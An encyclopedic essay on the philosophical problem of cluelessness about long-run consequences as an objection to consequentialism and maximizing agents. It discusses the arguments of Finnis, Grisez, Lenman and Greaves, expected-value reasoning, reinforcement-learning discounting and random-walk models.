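# Cluelessness about long-run consequences as an objection to maximizing agents

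## What a maximizing agent has to compare

In moral philosophy and decision theory, an agent is clueless when it wants to do whatever will have the best consequences but cannot tell which act that is, because no one can foresee most of what follows from any act. Philosophers mostly discuss cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the moral status of an act depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. A government that ought to pick the policy with the best total consequences seems unable to do so if nobody has any idea what those consequences are. The problem also arises outside morality, for any maximizing agent, meaning any human or artificial agent that chooses whichever available act scores highest on a measure of total outcome value.

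The legal philosopher John Finnis, a natural law theorist, argued in 1980 that the calculation consequentialists call for has no determinate result and no stopping point. James Lenman argued in 2000 that the effects we cannot foresee far outweigh the ones we can, so if consequentialism is true, we cannot say whether we act rightly. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thought Lenman's worry could be answered but raised a harder one. It concerns decisions in which specific reasons about the remote future support different options and it is unclear how to weigh them.

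### Consequences and the agents that rank them

The classic consequentialist theory is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides this theory into eleven claims, most of them logically independent. A philosopher can, for instance, deny that pleasure is the only good and still hold that rightness depends only on consequences, that only the best act is right, and that the value of the consequences is the total of the goods in them minus the bads.

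Consequentialism does not specify what is good. One consequentialist may want as much happiness as possible, another as much freedom, and another the survival of the species. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* article counts them all as consequentialists because they agree that only consequences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's broad definition even includes the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. That theory is absurd as morality, but somebody could build a machine to maximize goats. The machine would face much the same problem as the utilitarian, because the number of goats that will ever live in Texas is no easier to foresee than the amount of happiness.

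In this literature, an act's consequences include the act itself and everything it brings about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively suggests that these all count as consequences because they happen if the agent does this act rather than the alternatives. On this account, identifying a consequence already involves comparing acts. Tomorrow's sunrise is not a consequence of anybody's vote, because it will happen however that person votes.

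Judging acts by their consequences is not quite the same as maximizing. A consequentialist can hold that an act is right when its results are merely good enough. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, note that an agent can also evaluate acts by their consequences without obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions on preferences between gambles, and an agent that meets them behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a numerical utility function. A designer can write something close to a list of duties into a utility function, and an agent that maximizes it will look little like a utilitarian. Cluelessness is a problem for an agent to the extent that its utility function covers the total outcome, whatever moral theory that function resembles.

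### What "better" can mean

Suppose an official has to choose between two speed limits and wants the one with the better consequences. With the higher limit, more people die early on the roads, while with the lower one, everybody spends more time driving instead of doing something more enjoyable. The official could judge which limit is better by either of two standards, and these can give different answers.

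On the objective standard, one act is better than another if and only if its consequences are in fact better, regardless of what the agent believed or could have found out. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how harsh this can be. Alice meets a runaway teenager who needs money to get home and reasonably buys the teenager a bus ticket. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine what is right, Alice did wrong, and a defender of the objective standard can add only that nobody should blame her.

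Alice's decision to buy the bus ticket looks better under the expected-value standard. An agent using this standard lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products to get the act's expected value. The better act is the one with the higher expected value. Because such crashes are rare, buying the ticket had a high expected value at the time, and the later crash doesn't change that.

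The probabilities in this sum are credences, or degrees of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain is 70% confident of rain. Credences differ from chances out in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a coin-tossing machine so precise that the coin always lands on the same side, though the person pressing the button does not know which. The real chance of heads is 100% or zero, but the person's credence in heads should be a half. When calculating expected value, a half-chance of a good result is worth half as much as the result itself.

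An act can have a higher expected value than another and still probably turn out worse. Suppose one rescue plan saves one person for certain, while another has a 10% chance of saving a hundred people and otherwise saves nobody. The risky plan has an expected value of ten lives against one, but nine times out of ten the safe plan would do better. The expected-value standard weighs how much is at stake by how likely it is, rather than picking the act most likely to be objectively best. An agent who follows this standard accepts that it will often choose the act that turns out worse.

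Philosophers label these positions slightly differently. On PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism* page, objective consequentialism ranks outcomes by actual value and subjective consequentialism ranks them by expected value, while in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy "objective" also covers views based on objectively probable consequences. Philosophers also disagree about whether the credences that count are the ones the agent has or the ones the agent's evidence supports. Greaves makes most of her argument without choosing between them. The choice matters more for careless agents, whose actual credences can differ a lot from those their evidence supports.

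### Foreseeable and unforeseeable effects

Write V(A₁) for the value of everything that would follow from the first act and V(A₂) for the value of everything that would follow from the second. The quantity that interests a maximizing agent is the difference between them, and one can split it in two:

ΔV = V(A₁) − V(A₂) = F + U

When an agent compares two acts, the value of the first act's consequences minus the value of the second's is F + U, where F is the part that comes from foreseeable effects and U is the part that comes from all other effects. The first act is better on the objective standard if F + U is greater than zero, and on the expected-value standard if the expectation of F + U is greater than zero.

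Working with the difference already leaves the agent much less to estimate. Fred Feldman argued in 2006 that to know which of two acts has the higher expected value, an agent must first estimate the expected value of each, which would mean putting a figure on the whole future twice. Greaves replies that this is unnecessary. Whatever would happen under both speed limits is in both totals and cancels out when the official subtracts one from the other.

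Foreseeable effects are those the agent has overall reason to think more likely on one act than on another. They need not be probable. If an experiment raises the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to two in a billion, and the experimenter has reason to think so, the disaster belongs in F. They also need not be close in time. Geologists may have good reason to expect a nuclear waste store to leak in five thousand years at one site but not at another. So whether an effect belongs in F or U depends on what the agent has reason to believe, not on when the effect would occur.

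U has no natural end date, partly because an act's consequences include everything it brings about, at any time, and partly because small changes in timing affect who is born. If the speed limit changes, millions of people get home a little earlier or later than they would have. Greaves points out that a delay of a few seconds in sexual intercourse is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so some of the children conceived that night will be different children from the ones who would otherwise have been born. Changing the speed limit is then an identity-affecting act, one that changes which particular people will later exist. Those people will work, travel, marry and have children of their own, all of which will disturb the timing of other lives, and the process can continue through every later generation. It could end with the extinction of everyone it might affect,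 but neither standard of betterness includes an earlier date after which consequences no longer count.

Nobody can say what U is for a speed limit, but it may still be possible to say what its expectation is. A person who knows only that a coin has two sides cannot say how it will land, but can still be quite sure what a bet on it is worth. Lenman and Greaves disagree in large part about whether ignorance of the far future is like ignorance of the coin. The expectation of U might be zero, a large positive or negative number, or no single number at all.

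### The planner's version

Engineers who build artificial agents have their own way of writing down a maximizing agent's task. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score, the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation it may meet. The standard aim is to choose the policy with the greatest

E[ Σ γ^t · r_t ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, T.

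The E stands for expectation, so this is an expected-value standard. The reward r_t is the number the agent's measure of value assigns to what happens at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now. The horizon T is the time up to which the agent counts consequences.

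When γ is 1 and T is infinite, the formula gives the consequentialist's total, in which every moment counts equally. A lower γ gives later moments less weight, and a finite T leaves out everything after it. Consequentialists who want the whole total cannot change either setting, or at least would have to justify doing so.

The formula only partly matches the philosophy. In a textbook problem, the expectation uses the environment's true probabilities, but a planner acting in the world has only its own model, which plays the role of a person's credences. The formula also adds up value step by step, while some consequentialists reject adding altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists one such view, holistic consequentialism, which compares the whole world that results from an act with the whole world that would result from not doing it. On this view, a world where a crime is punished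 can be better than one where it goes unpunished, even though the punishment adds pain.

### Hard to apply, or without an answer

People who say that a maximizing agent "cannot know" what to do may be making either of two complaints. The first is that there is a right answer, but finding it would take more information or computing than anyone has. The trillion-trillionth digit of π, for example, is hard to find but has a definite value. The second, more serious complaint is that the maximizing standard doesn't determine an answer even in principle. The infinite series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no sum in the ordinary sense, because its running total alternates between 1 and 0 without settling down. To tell the two complaints apart, we can ask whether the difficulty would remain for an agent with unlimited knowledge and unlimited time.

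Consequentialists have long answered the complaint that their standard is hard to apply by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund without forecasting. Similarly, a utilitarian may do best by following ordinary moral rules. This reply works only if someone can tell which procedures do well by the criterion. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) records the worry that if we cannot know total consequences, consequentialism may be no use even for deciding on a decision procedure.

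Even deep ignorance of an act's long-run consequences does not by itself show that there are no facts about them. Dale Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares cluelessness with scepticism about the external world. Few people who fail to refute the sceptic conclude that there are no facts about the world, and Dorsey argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than the sceptic's argument troubles realists.

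Still, the objective standard is guaranteed to have an answer only under some further assumption. Greaves assumes determinism, so that exactly one course of history would have followed from any act, described precisely enough. The description has to be precise because "toss the coin" covers many slightly different movements of the hand, some ending in heads and some in tails, and there may be no fact about which result an untossed coin would have had. Greaves thinks that dropping the assumption would complicate the discussion without changing anything that matters. But Alan Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, holds that the objective standard makes no sense on one understanding and has a startling metaphysical presupposition on another.

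The expected-value standard can fail to give an answer in a different way, because it needs credences as its input. If an agent's evidence doesn't support any particular credence about the far future, the agent can't complete the calculation, even if what will happen is definite. This gap in knowledge may then leave the agent with no verdict on the expected-value standard, whereas on the objective standard it is only a practical obstacle. The force of the objection therefore depends on which standard the objector has in mind.

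Some of the questions that follow can be answered from the premises of Finnis, Lenman and Greaves, including what each of them takes to be indeterminate and whether someone who rejects consequentialism but still cares about consequences is any better off. The effect of a smaller γ or a nearer T on a planner's choices is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but whether anything justifies choosing them is both a moral and a technical question. How far ahead anyone can predict the effects of an act is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between kinds of act. There is still no agreement on what a rational agent should believe and do when its reasons about the remote future conflict.

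## Finnis: the calculation has no determinate result and no place to stop

Finnis (2011) attacks consequentialism in the fifth chapter of *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, which lists nine requirements of reasonable choice. He defends calculation as part of the sixth, efficiency, under which people should use methods that work and judge their actions partly by the results. He thinks consequentialists go wrong by substituting this one requirement for all the others. The second edition leaves the 1980 argument almost unchanged, and in a new postscript Finnis writes that the section on consequences "can stand". Much of the underlying theory comes from the American philosopher Germain Grisez, who had his own version of the objection.

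Finnis attacks the consequentialist instruction to always choose whichever act promises the most net good overall and over the long run, "so far as one can see". He calls it "senseless" even though that last phrase excuses people for what they cannot foresee, so his objection is not just that it demands too much foresight. Over about ten pages he argues that human goods cannot be added together and that the alternatives to any act are endless, and he remarks that the side effects of every choice are incalculable. He makes these points close together, but they differ a good deal in strength.

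### Goods without a common scale

Finnis counts seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He holds that they are incommensurable, meaning that they share no scale on which anyone could add or compare amounts of them. Seeking the greatest net good is then like trying to add the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. Each is a quantity, but the three have no total. Human goods would have a total only if people had a single goal, which Finnis thinks only a fanatic believes, or if their many goals had some common factor, such as the satisfaction of desire. He rejects satisfaction of desire as the common factor because it would give the desire to keep people ignorant the same initial claim as the love of knowledge. Desires also differ in kind, so someone can compare wanting tea with wanting coffee, but not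 either of them with wanting to be a good father. People could stipulate a conversion rate between square inches and ounces, but they would then be adopting a system of measurement, which is very different from calculating with one.

That last concession applies to a maximizing agent if its designer has fixed the exchange rates between goods, or if it cares about only one thing, like the machine that maximizes goats in Texas. Such an agent can add without difficulty. Finnis would deny only that anyone could have discovered the rates by reasoning, so the agent's "best" act is the best by rates that somebody picked.

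Incommensurability still allows some comparisons. A remedy that relieves pain and also heals is better than one that only relieves pain, and no common scale is needed to see this. Finnis (1990) grants in a footnote to *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* that one option can "dominate" the rest in this way. Dominance is common among remedies but probably very rare among total consequences, because an act that changes who will be born for centuries will almost certainly leave somebody worse off with respect to some good than the alternative would have.

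### Alternatives without end

Finnis argues that even if goods could be added up, the instruction to maximize them would be incomplete, like a prize for "writing the most essays in the shortest time". Nobody could say whether the winner is the person who brings three essays tomorrow or the one who brings twelve next week. Consequentialists likewise must choose between the greatest total, the greatest average, the most for the worst-off and equal shares for everyone, and the idea of maximizing doesn't determine which to choose or whose good to count. By Finnis's account, Jeremy Bentham wavered for sixty years over whether utilitarianism was about his own happiness or everybody's.

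A consequentialist can fill these gaps by choosing an answer and sticking to it, but the next gap seems harder to fill. The method requires people to pick the act that can be expected to do more good than any alternative, but people have innumerable alternatives. Finnis writes that a genuine assessment of them "could never end, and could begin anywhere", and so "should never begin at all, in reason".

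He makes the point in four sentences without an example, but the official choosing between two speed limits can illustrate it. The official could also pick any limit in between, or vary the limit by road, hour and weather. The official could instead spend the afternoon inspecting bridges, resign and train as a nurse, or give away a year's salary. Each is an alternative to signing the order, and each would have consequences that continue as long as those of the speed limit. An official who compares two limits has therefore considered only two of the alternatives, and nobody could list them all.

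### Side effects that nobody can calculate

Finnis's remark about side effects comes a few pages later, in a section on respecting basic goods. Someone who commits to a life of scholarship will not save the people they could have saved as a doctor. They will also contribute less to producing material goods, and their research into one question will leave others unanswered. Finnis says that every choice has such side effects and that their consequences are "incalculable".

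This is the closest Finnis comes to the worry that later writers call cluelessness, but he doesn't use it, as Lenman does, to question whether anyone acts rightly. He concludes that it is always reasonable to ignore some side effects and often reasonable to ignore all of them. He wants to separate damage that a person chooses from damage that merely follows, a distinction that is morally very important in his theory. He offers the scholar's case as an illustration and doesn't argue that the effects are incalculable.

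### What unlimited knowledge would change

Finnis says that consequentialist method is unworkable, "and notoriously so", but he treats this as the lesser fault. Before he discusses the endless alternatives, he adds that the method would still be arbitrary even "if human limitations could be surmounted". His claim can therefore be tested against an agent with unlimited knowledge and time.

The incommensurability argument passes it. An agent that knew everything that would follow from an act could list all the goods and harms but could not total them. Finnis denies that anyone can evaluate consequences on a common scale, even consequences "foreseen as certain". In the 1990 article he applies the point to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge, who has superhuman powers and finds the one right answer to hard cases. Dworkin's judge ranks possible rulings by their fit with existing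 law and by their moral soundness. Finnis replies that when the two rankings disagree, looking for the right answer is like looking for the American novel that is "most romantic and shortest", a search that would be no easier for someone who had read every American novel.

The remark about side effects is weaker. If "incalculable" means that people can't trace the effects, an agent with unlimited knowledge still could. If it means that nobody could add them up even after tracing them, the remark repeats the incommensurability argument.

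The objection that the alternatives are endless is harder to judge. An infinite set of options can still have a best member. There are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, but x(1 − x) is greatest at one half, and a student can prove this without trying them all. Some infinite sets do have no best member. If a person will receive as many happy days as the number they write down, no number is best. But real agents have limited resources, and their choices are probably seldom like this.

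Finnis has a stronger point when he puts quotation marks around "open" and "available". Suppose the official could give away a year's salary but would never go through with it. Philosophers disagree about whether such an act is among a person's options. Knowing every fact about the official would not settle this, because they disagree about what counts as an option. The alternatives argument therefore applies even to an agent with unlimited knowledge, to the extent that the set of options is ill-defined. The length of the list alone would not be a problem for an agent with unlimited time.

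### Whether a shortlist is enough

People deal with endless alternatives by considering only a few. This doesn't change which act is right on the objective standard, because the best of three acts may be much worse than a fourth that nobody thought of. A consequentialist can accept that and defend the shortlist as a decision procedure, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the list and when it is long enough.

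An agent with credences can sometimes work out when to stop. Suppose the official thinks that each further policy is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and that investigating it costs 2 on the same scale. If the best policy found so far is worth z, the expected gain from investigating one more is

(100 − z)² / 200.

If the official already has a policy worth 50, the expected gain from looking further is 12.5, which exceeds the cost, so it is worth continuing. If the policy is worth 90, the expected gain is only 0.5, which is less than the cost. The expected gain equals the cost at z = 80, so the official should stop at the first policy worth 80 or more. The assessment therefore has a definite stopping point, even though the number of possible policies is unlimited. If the policies all look alike beforehand, it makes no difference where the official begins.

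This answers the claim that the assessment could never end, but it relies on several assumptions that Finnis would not grant. The official needs a common scale for the policies and the time spent on them, and needs credences about policies nobody has yet examined. The calculation also depends on an investigation revealing a policy's worth. If that worth includes consequences centuries away, the investigation itself needs a stopping point. So a shortlist answers the alternatives argument for an agent that already has a scale and usable credences, but it doesn't help an agent get them.

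Without them, the agent has to stop at a list that is "good enough", and Finnis argues against that too. Dworkin once proposed that judges should first discard rulings that fit existing law too poorly and then choose the morally soundest of the rest. Finnis compares this to searching for the funniest novel among those that are short "enough". Judges would have to decide how much fit is adequate, presumably by weighing fit against soundness again, and so on without end. An agent who must justify every step by calculation before taking it faces the same regress when deciding how long a shortlist should be. The agent can escape by starting from a habitual list, but then the limits come from habit rather than calculation.

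Grisez thinks this always happens. In *Christian Moral Principles* (1983), he replies to the theologian Richard McCormick, who defended a form of consequentialism. He argues that choice itself limits which options, consequences and persons a deliberator takes into account. Deliberation stops when someone decides, so their list contains only what they had considered by then. They have not compared it with the longer list they might have made.

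### How people get a result anyway

In *The Object of Morality* (1971), the Oxford philosopher G. J. Warnock answered objections of this sort by saying that moral problems are difficult anyway, and that people clearly do "somehow" compare one happiness with another. Finnis agrees in his notes that they do. People can roughly compare some goods once they have reasonably adopted commitments and relationships that give those goods a place in their lives. They can compare costs and benefits more precisely once they have a concrete goal. Consequentialists take a method that works within a framework of such commitments and goals and offer it as a replacement for that framework, which Finnis calls "a sort of category mistake".

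When people do this, Finnis argues, they get a definite answer by focusing on something they already want. For example, a government wants to raise national wealth by collectivizing farms. Its planners focus on "the" good consequences of success and "the" bad consequences of failure, and so their calculation favors the quickest and cheapest way to get what they want, including the liquidation of the farmers. Finnis's other cases include the fire-bombing of civilians to end a war and the fraudulent cover-up that gets a president re-elected. A critic could also condemn any of these on consequentialist grounds by considering different alternatives, longer-term effects or the lives the victims might have had. Finnis thinks the critic's calculation would be just as senseless as the planners'. He says the conclusion in such cases always comes from something other than the calculation.

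The examples show that whoever controls the list of options and the stopping point can usually get the answer they want, though the examples don't support "always". A consequentialist can fairly reply that the planners calculated badly, since they left out most of what happened to the farmers. But to make this reply in general, the consequentialist needs some idea of what a complete calculation would include, which raises the problem of endless alternatives again.

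Grisez (1977), in *Choice and Consequentialism*, gives a similar diagnosis. When consequentialists feel sure which good is greater, he writes, they mean "the good which anyone with my previous commitments would prefer". On his account, they project this preference onto the options and then treat it as a fact about them. McCormick partly agreed, but said that people who go to war for their freedom do somehow weigh life against liberty, "in fear and trembling". Grisez replied that such people weigh the two in the act of choosing, which is too late to guide the choice.

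Grisez argues in *Christian Moral Principles* that we cannot make even rough estimates of overall good, because an estimate is a guess based on experience with measurements, and nobody can estimate what nobody could in principle measure. This seems too strict, since people could tell which of two pans was hotter long before anyone built a thermometer. But they were judging a single quantity, temperature, and Finnis and Grisez deny that any single quantity underlies judgments of overall good.

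### Grisez's argument from choice

Grisez also has an argument that Finnis's 1980 section on consequences doesn't contain. It starts from the idea that people who deliberate are torn between options, each of which attracts them in some way the other doesn't. Suppose the goods are measurable and one option promises more. Someone who knows this has every reason to choose that option that they had to choose the other, plus an extra one, so they have no reason left to choose the lesser good. But it makes sense to tell people what they ought to do only if they might do something else. Grisez concludes that people who know the greater good don't need the consequentialist's advice, while for people who still have a choice to make, "greater good" has no definite meaning yet. In the easy cases, where one option offers everything the other does and more, people choose only in the sense that a computer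 can.

An obvious objection is that people often knowingly choose the lesser good out of fear or laziness. Finnis concedes in a note that fear of pain can move someone to act against reason, but calls this irrelevant because consequentialism is supposed to be a way of weighing reasons against other reasons. In *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, Boyle, Grisez and Finnis defend the argument against the critics Robert McKim and Peter Simpson, repeating that a person cannot choose, in the morally significant sense, an option that promises definitely more good than any other. Luban (1990), in *Incommensurable Values, Rational Choice, and Moral Absolutes*, disagrees and argues that a decision could have moral significance even if reason could settle it.

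Luban seems to have the stronger argument. Working out which option is better often takes effort that people would rather not make, so "find out what is best and do it" can be useful advice. Grisez's argument also hardly bears on maximizing agents, because an agent that always takes the highest-scoring act doesn't need to be able to choose wrongly. Grisez may have shown that such an agent isn't making moral choices, but there could still be a highest-scoring act for it to find.

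### The unknown future and providence

Finnis's section on consequences is more about the breadth of people's choices than about the length of the future. His definition of consequentialism includes the words "in the long run", and the critics of forced collectivization he discusses can appeal to long-term effects. But he never argues there, or in the 1990 article, that the calculation fails because the future has no end. The nearest passage in the book is in the 2011 postscript, where he describes morality as choosing in an "open horizon". This includes the rest of a person's life, whose last circumstances no one can foresee, and the human community's extension into "its unknown future". He is commenting there on his earlier advice to have a coherent plan of life, and he does not use this remark against consequentialists.

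In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez asks how many other courses of action a person must think of and how far they must investigate the consequences. He says that philosophers have had no cogent answer for more than a century. He denies that human beings are responsible for the greater good "generally and in the long run", because only God knows what it is. He refers readers to his own article, *Against Consequentialism* (1978), for admissions by consequentialists that the calculation is impossible. Finnis's notes also cite this article.

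Finnis discusses God's knowledge of the future in a note on plans of life. Aristotle stressed that chance can upset anybody's plans, and he rejected the idea of providence. Plato had accepted it, and Stoic and Christian thinkers brought it into the discussion of human affairs. According to Thomas Aquinas, God's wisdom makes everything contribute to the good of the universe. But Finnis points out that, for Aquinas, we do not know what God wills in particular cases and have to rely on general principles of reason and the general forms of human good. A believer therefore cannot solve the problem of remote consequences by doing whatever God wants done, even if providence guarantees that things turn out for the best.

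Grisez goes further by considering someone who believes that God permits evil only to draw good from it, and that the right act is the one with the best results overall. He argues that this person, when in doubt, should "try anything", because whatever they manage to do must fit into the divine plan. He thinks the absurdity of this advice shows that consequentialists confuse human responsibility with God's. This argument is a problem only for people who believe in providence, but his questions about how many options to consider and how far to trace their effects are just as awkward for an atheist.

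This argument does not make Finnis indifferent to the distant future. In a footnote he quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who thought it wrong to risk the continuation of human life even if continuing it would not maximize total happiness. Barry based this conviction on a sense of the "cosmic impertinence" of ending the human story, not on any injury to people who would never be born. One can hold this view without adding up the good and bad in the future.

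### Where calculation belongs

Finnis gives consequences a large role. He warns that his argument does not allow people to ignore foreseeable effects or consider only their good intentions. When damage to someone is unavoidable, it is reasonable to prefer stunning to wounding, wounding to maiming, and maiming to death. Where it is reasonable to have a market, prices allow people to compare costs and profits. An engineer with a definite objective can use cost-benefit analysis to choose between techniques. Once a person has settled on a scholarly career, or a country has chosen war, they can often measure the advantages of different ways of pursuing it. Each of these comparisons involves a single good, a fixed goal, or priorities already set by an earlier commitment. The other requirements still apply, so no favourable balance of costs and benefits can justify a project that involves intentionally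 killing the innocent.

Finnis finds the same pattern in law. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. Finnis argues that the limits of "reasonable foresight", and the standard of "reasonable care", come almost entirely from a society's commitments and moral judgments, even though the test can look like a limited form of consequentialism in which people must maximize good as far as they can reasonably see. Following the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, he also notes that judges who consider the consequences of a ruling are mostly asking which decisions they would then have to give in other cases, and whether those would be acceptable. They judge this by their society's established commitments and don't need a single scale of value.

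His example in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* is again a speed limit. A community that lets people drive faster than ten miles an hour has decided, by custom and law, to treat the extra deaths and injuries as not too great. Another community could keep everyone to ten miles an hour and accept the economic costs, and Finnis thinks reason offers no ground for criticizing it. Human reaction times, the fragility of human bodies and the community's tolerance of other dangers are all relevant to the decision, but they leave more than one reasonable answer. Once the community has settled on one, people can apply it quite strictly, so a driver who habitually does sixty cannot call another driver negligent merely for going faster than ten.

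The likelihood of an accident is still a question of fact, but a court relies on the community's commitments to decide how likely it had to be before a reasonable person would have taken care. The court can stop at what was reasonably foreseeable because its job is to resolve a dispute, which it can do without knowing everything that followed from the collision. A maximizing agent that stopped there would leave out effects that belong in its total.

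## Lenman: unforeseeable effects swamp foreseeable ones, and the expected-value reply

James Lenman's article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) is about effects that a maximizing agent must count, even though a court can leave them out. His argument works even if Finnis is wrong about common scales and endless alternatives. An agent with a single measure of value and only two acts to choose from still can't tell which act is better, because almost all the consequences of either are unforeseeable.

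### From one birth to the rest of history

Lenman starts from identity-affecting acts, which change who will later exist. Killing someone, having a child and having an abortion clearly do this. Other acts do it indirectly, by leading up to a death or a conception. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the article, he thinks a very large number of seemingly trivial acts are identity-affecting.

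He then claims that identity-affecting acts normally have massive causal ramifications, meaning that their effects multiply through later history in ways nobody can trace. One of his reasons, given in Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025), is that some causal systems are "extremely sensitive to very small and localized variations" in their starting conditions. In one of Lenman's examples, someone saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. At the time, the rescue could only have looked like a good deed. Yet Hitler would never have been born without it, so the Holocaust is among its consequences.

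A historian might doubt that a single birth matters so much. The MIT notes suggest that the Holocaust might have happened without Hitler, and Tolstoy thought that even Napoleon had no real effect on events. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), finds this implausible. He points out that even if most people make no difference to history and most small disturbances have no lasting effect, the argument needs only a few people who matter as much as Hitler, Lenin or Mao did, because an act that changes who is born will sooner or later add or remove such a person.

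In Lenman's view, the foreseeable effects of an act (F) are therefore tiny compared with its unforeseeable effects (U). So if the objective standard is correct, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly, including in most of their morally important acts.

Consequentialists could accept all this and keep their theory, so Lenman needs a further premise to refute them. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in an online reply that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, takes this premise to be that an adequate ethical theory must guide action. The MIT notes reconstruct the end of the argument without mentioning guidance. In their version, starting the Holocaust was a dramatically identity-affecting act, so if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But anyone can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.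 A consequentialist who denies that moral theories must guide people still has to answer this version.

### Ripples that do not fade

Two earlier consequentialists had hoped that remote effects were too small to matter. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the further off an event is, the more it depends on circumstances that would be the same whichever act the agent chose. An act's later effects would then be only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Moore was more cautious, and mostly insisted that somebody had to show something of this kind, or no judgment of right and wrong could claim even to be probable.

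Greaves rejects the comparison with a pond. She imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Like a change in the speed limit, this alters which children other people conceive, and what those children do matters far more than helping the lady cross. The number of people affected also grows with each generation. Hajek agrees that the effects of ordinary acts grow over time.

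A ripple shrinks because a fixed amount of energy spreads over a widening circle. An act's effects need not have a fixed total, since a child who would not otherwise have existed adds a lifetime of new activity. Moore may have been partly right, because an act's influence on the probabilities of later histories could fade if the world contains enough chance events. But the histories themselves could still diverge, so this would not support his claim that the actual differences become trifling.

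### Why the later effects do not cancel

Large remote effects would not undermine people's judgments if the good ones offset the bad ones. According to Greaves, Dorsey found this plausible a priori but admitted that no evidence supported it. She also attributes the idea to Cowen, at least for "big" acts, although Cowen writes that we cannot count on all or even most disturbances to cancel out.

Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show what is wrong with the idea. A random walk is a running total that moves up or down by chance at each step. Suppose that helping the old lady brings a foreseeable gain of 1, followed by 10,000 later effects. Each of these is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the others are. Call their sum S. For a large number n of such effects, the average size of S, ignoring its sign, is close to

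√(2n/π),

which is about 80 when n is 10,000.

Most of the good and bad effects offset each other, since 10,000 of them leave a balance of only about 80. As a proportion of n, the balance shrinks as n grows, which may be why cancellation sounds reasonable. But the agent needs the balance to be smaller than the foreseeable gain, and it is about eighty times as large. With a million later effects, its average size is about 800.

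Helping turns out better whenever 1 + S is greater than zero. An even number of steps of +1 or −1 always adds up to an even number, so the foreseeable gain decides the matter only if S is exactly zero, which has a probability of about 0.008. In every other case the later effects decide it, and they are as likely to favor one act as the other. The probability that helping turns out better is therefore

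½ + ½ × 0.008 = 0.504.

Real effects vary in size and depend on each other, but this hardly helps. Greaves compares everything one child will do in a lifetime with everything the alternative child would have done. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the difference in value were smaller than the value of one old lady crossing the road safely. She concludes that nobody can justifiably have a credence much above 50% that either of two acts is objectively better. She therefore thinks Lenman is right about the objective standard.

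### Mirror-image stories

The expected-value standard gives a different result in the same example. The average of S over all the possibilities, this time counting its sign, is zero, so the expected advantage of helping is 1 + 0 = 1. It would stay exactly 1 as the number of later effects grew to a million or a billion, even though the probability that helping turns out better would approach a half.

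In the example, good and bad effects are equally likely by stipulation. Greaves has to show that a reasonable person would think the same about a real act. She considers an unforeseeable effect such as a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to this dictator, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which walking past her does. A reasonable person would therefore give the two stories equal credence. The dictator is then equally likely on either act and doesn't affect the difference between their expected values. If the same is true of every unforeseeable effect, the expectation of U is zero, and the foreseeable effects alone determine which act has the higher expected value.

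Ignorance of this kind is simple cluelessness: for every story about the remote future that favors one act, an equally plausible opposite story favors the other. Greaves makes a much weaker claim than the cancellation defense, though the two can sound alike. She claims that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, not that they will actually cancel. Similarly, a gambler who tosses a fair coin 10,000 times for a dollar a toss will probably finish well ahead or well behind, even though the expected value of the bet is zero.

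Consequentialists can use this reply in two ways. Some say the right act is the one with the highest expected value, and so reject Lenman's premise that actual consequences determine what is right. Others keep actual consequences as the criterion of rightness and use expected value only to make decisions. They accept that they rarely know which act is right, but deny that this leaves them without guidance.

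### Lenman's objection to indifference

Lenman objects that the reply depends on the principle of indifference, which he thinks is false. Under this principle, if someone has no more evidence for any one of several mutually exclusive possibilities than for any other, they must give each the same credence, assuming that one of them is true. Greaves says that a widespread consensus of philosophers, including Ian Hacking, Bas van Fraassen and Elliott Sober, agrees with Lenman.

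The usual reason for rejecting it is that people can divide the same possibilities in many ways. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single color. You have no evidence about whether the book will be red, so the principle seems to require a credence of a half in red and a half in not-red. But you also have no evidence favoring any particular color. If there are five possible colors, the principle seems to require a credence of one fifth in red, which contradicts the first answer.

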